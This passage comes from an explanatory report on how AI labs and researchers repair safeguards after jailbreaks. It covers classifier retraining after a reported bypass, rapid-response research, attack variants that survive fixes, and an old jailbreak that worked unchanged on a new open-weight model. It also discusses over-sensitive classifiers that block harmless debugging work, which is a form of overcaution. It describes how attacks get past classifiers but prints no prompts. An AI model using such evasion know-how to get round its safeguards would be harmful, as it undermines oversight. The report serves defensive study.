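6. Add the attack and its variants to the regression tests for later models and classifiers.
7. Inform partners, the authorities and any other developers whose models may have the same weakness.

The order of the steps matters. A lab that skips the comparison in step 2 may spend weeks blocking something people can get from any free model. If it measures false alarms only after the update goes live, customers will run into them before the lab knows how common they are.

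Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, compared Fable 5 with other models, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The reported technique now fails in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, consider them extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic published no figures from CAISI's tests. CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, so its approval was probably important in getting them lifted.

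Anthropic also didn't break down the 99% figure, including how many variants it tried and whether it had kept any of them out of training. The figure is good evidence that copying Amazon's method no longer works, but little evidence of whether a modified version would.

The fix does little to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's own comparison. The new classifier therefore makes a difference only on code where Fable 5 would find something that Opus 4.8 can't.

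The last step, informing others, became partly mandatory. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments.

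### What the repair cost

Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Users had already found the first version too strict.

A lab can measure how many more harmless requests a new classifier blocks by replaying the same requests through the old and new classifiers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier blocks 200 of 10,000 harmless coding requests and the new one blocks 300. The false alarm rate has risen from 2% to 3%, so a programmer whose coding agent sends 200 requests a day would be interrupted six times a day instead of four. The lab could also read the newly blocked requests to see which kinds of work the new classifier wrongly flags, then add examples of that work to the next round of training.

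Before the repair, Moussouris predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened. Routine debugging is a large part of defensive work, and most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos 5, while attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that US orders don't cover. She also expects other US developers to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government doesn't single them out.

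Her argument is strongest for this finding, where the dangerous request and the useful one are identical, so the lab has to allow both, block both or find out who is asking. It is less convincing as a case against strict classifiers in general. Fable 5's safety margin exists to keep people away from abilities that other models lack, and Kimi's ability to repair a simple flaw doesn't mean it could do what Mythos does.

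### Learning from one example

Training a classifier on a newly reported attack is difficult because the lab may have only one or two examples. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere worked on this problem in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that labs get better at blocking whole classes of jailbreak soon after seeing the first example, instead of hoping for a perfect defence.

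Peng and colleagues took six known attack techniques and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then summarised the trick in the example and wrote new attacks that used it for other harmful goals, with 1,000 attempts per technique. They call this step proliferation. They tried five ways of using the results, including text filters, extra instructions for the model and retraining the classifier that screens incoming requests.

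Retraining the classifier worked best, cutting the success rate of the six techniques by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three target models. Most of that reduction came from proliferation, which means generating new attacks from the original examples. In a test that included unfamiliar variants, about 12% of attacks succeeded against a classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% against one trained on the generated attacks.

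The retrained classifier blocked hardly any more harmless requests than before, but the test was easy. The requests came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the researchers had filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few would have looked like an attack. The classifier had also trained on harmless requests from the same collection. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that false alarms occur among legitimate requests that closely resemble those a classifier is meant to block.

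*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that deals with this directly. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update the classifier it sells. For each new threat, language models generate roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with illegal gambling, all the harmless examples are on that subject too, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking the whole topic.

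An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which its models couldn't write good examples.

The updates can also reduce false alarms. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of attacks that used a certain kind of role-play, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless role-play requests in the test. After the update, it caught 98% of the attacks and blocked 1.7% of the harmless requests. Ming and colleagues tested only single requests and single exchanges, so the results don't apply to attacks that develop over a long conversation.

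Before an update goes live, the system checks that performance on earlier threats hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. This regression test is useful, but it compares each version only with the one before, so a classifier could lose 4 points in each of five updates and pass every time. Scores on the earliest threat barely changed at Sangfor, but a lab copying the method should also compare each version with the best past result.

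Other researchers have automated the search for new attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and research at regular intervals, such as weekly, and incorporates what it finds. It picks datasets partly by popularity, so an attacker might be able to introduce bad examples by promoting a dataset that contains them. For this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each threat.

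### Why relatives of a blocked attack survive

A classifier is most reliable on requests that resemble its training examples. Peng and colleagues measured how much protection is lost on less familiar requests. For each technique, they kept one variant out of training, such as a request in Morse code when the training examples had used other codes. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the unseen variants. The unseen variants therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% share that remained for the familiar versions.

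Attacks that are less similar to the one a fix targets get through even more often. By June, Sangfor had updated its classifier five times, including against attacks in classical Chinese and role-play attacks. Those updates had raised its score on requests disguised as mathematical notation only from 58 to 69 on the same 100-point scale, which was far from enough protection. After a sixth update aimed at that disguise, the score was 97.

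Real attackers also react to the fix. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes tests in which attacks that adapted after each failure defeated two jailbreak defences.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that even a fast repair may not be enough when a single answer would do serious harm. The lab also has to find out about the attack first.

### The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek

Some developers don't block even publicly known attacks. In spring 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct harmful request. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort.

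Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time and took the researchers 45 and 150 minutes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were as detailed as usual.

DeepSeek's own staff could have found the first problem before release by running one old prompt on the new model. FAR.AI drew a similar conclusion about other companies in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* noted that every weakness FAR.AI had found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed.

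The timing matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service and train the next version to resist the attack, but anyone with a copy of V4-Pro can keep using the jailbreak on it. Anthropic cut off its users' access to Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the order, but no order could make DeepSeek withdraw the copies of V4-Pro that people have downloaded.
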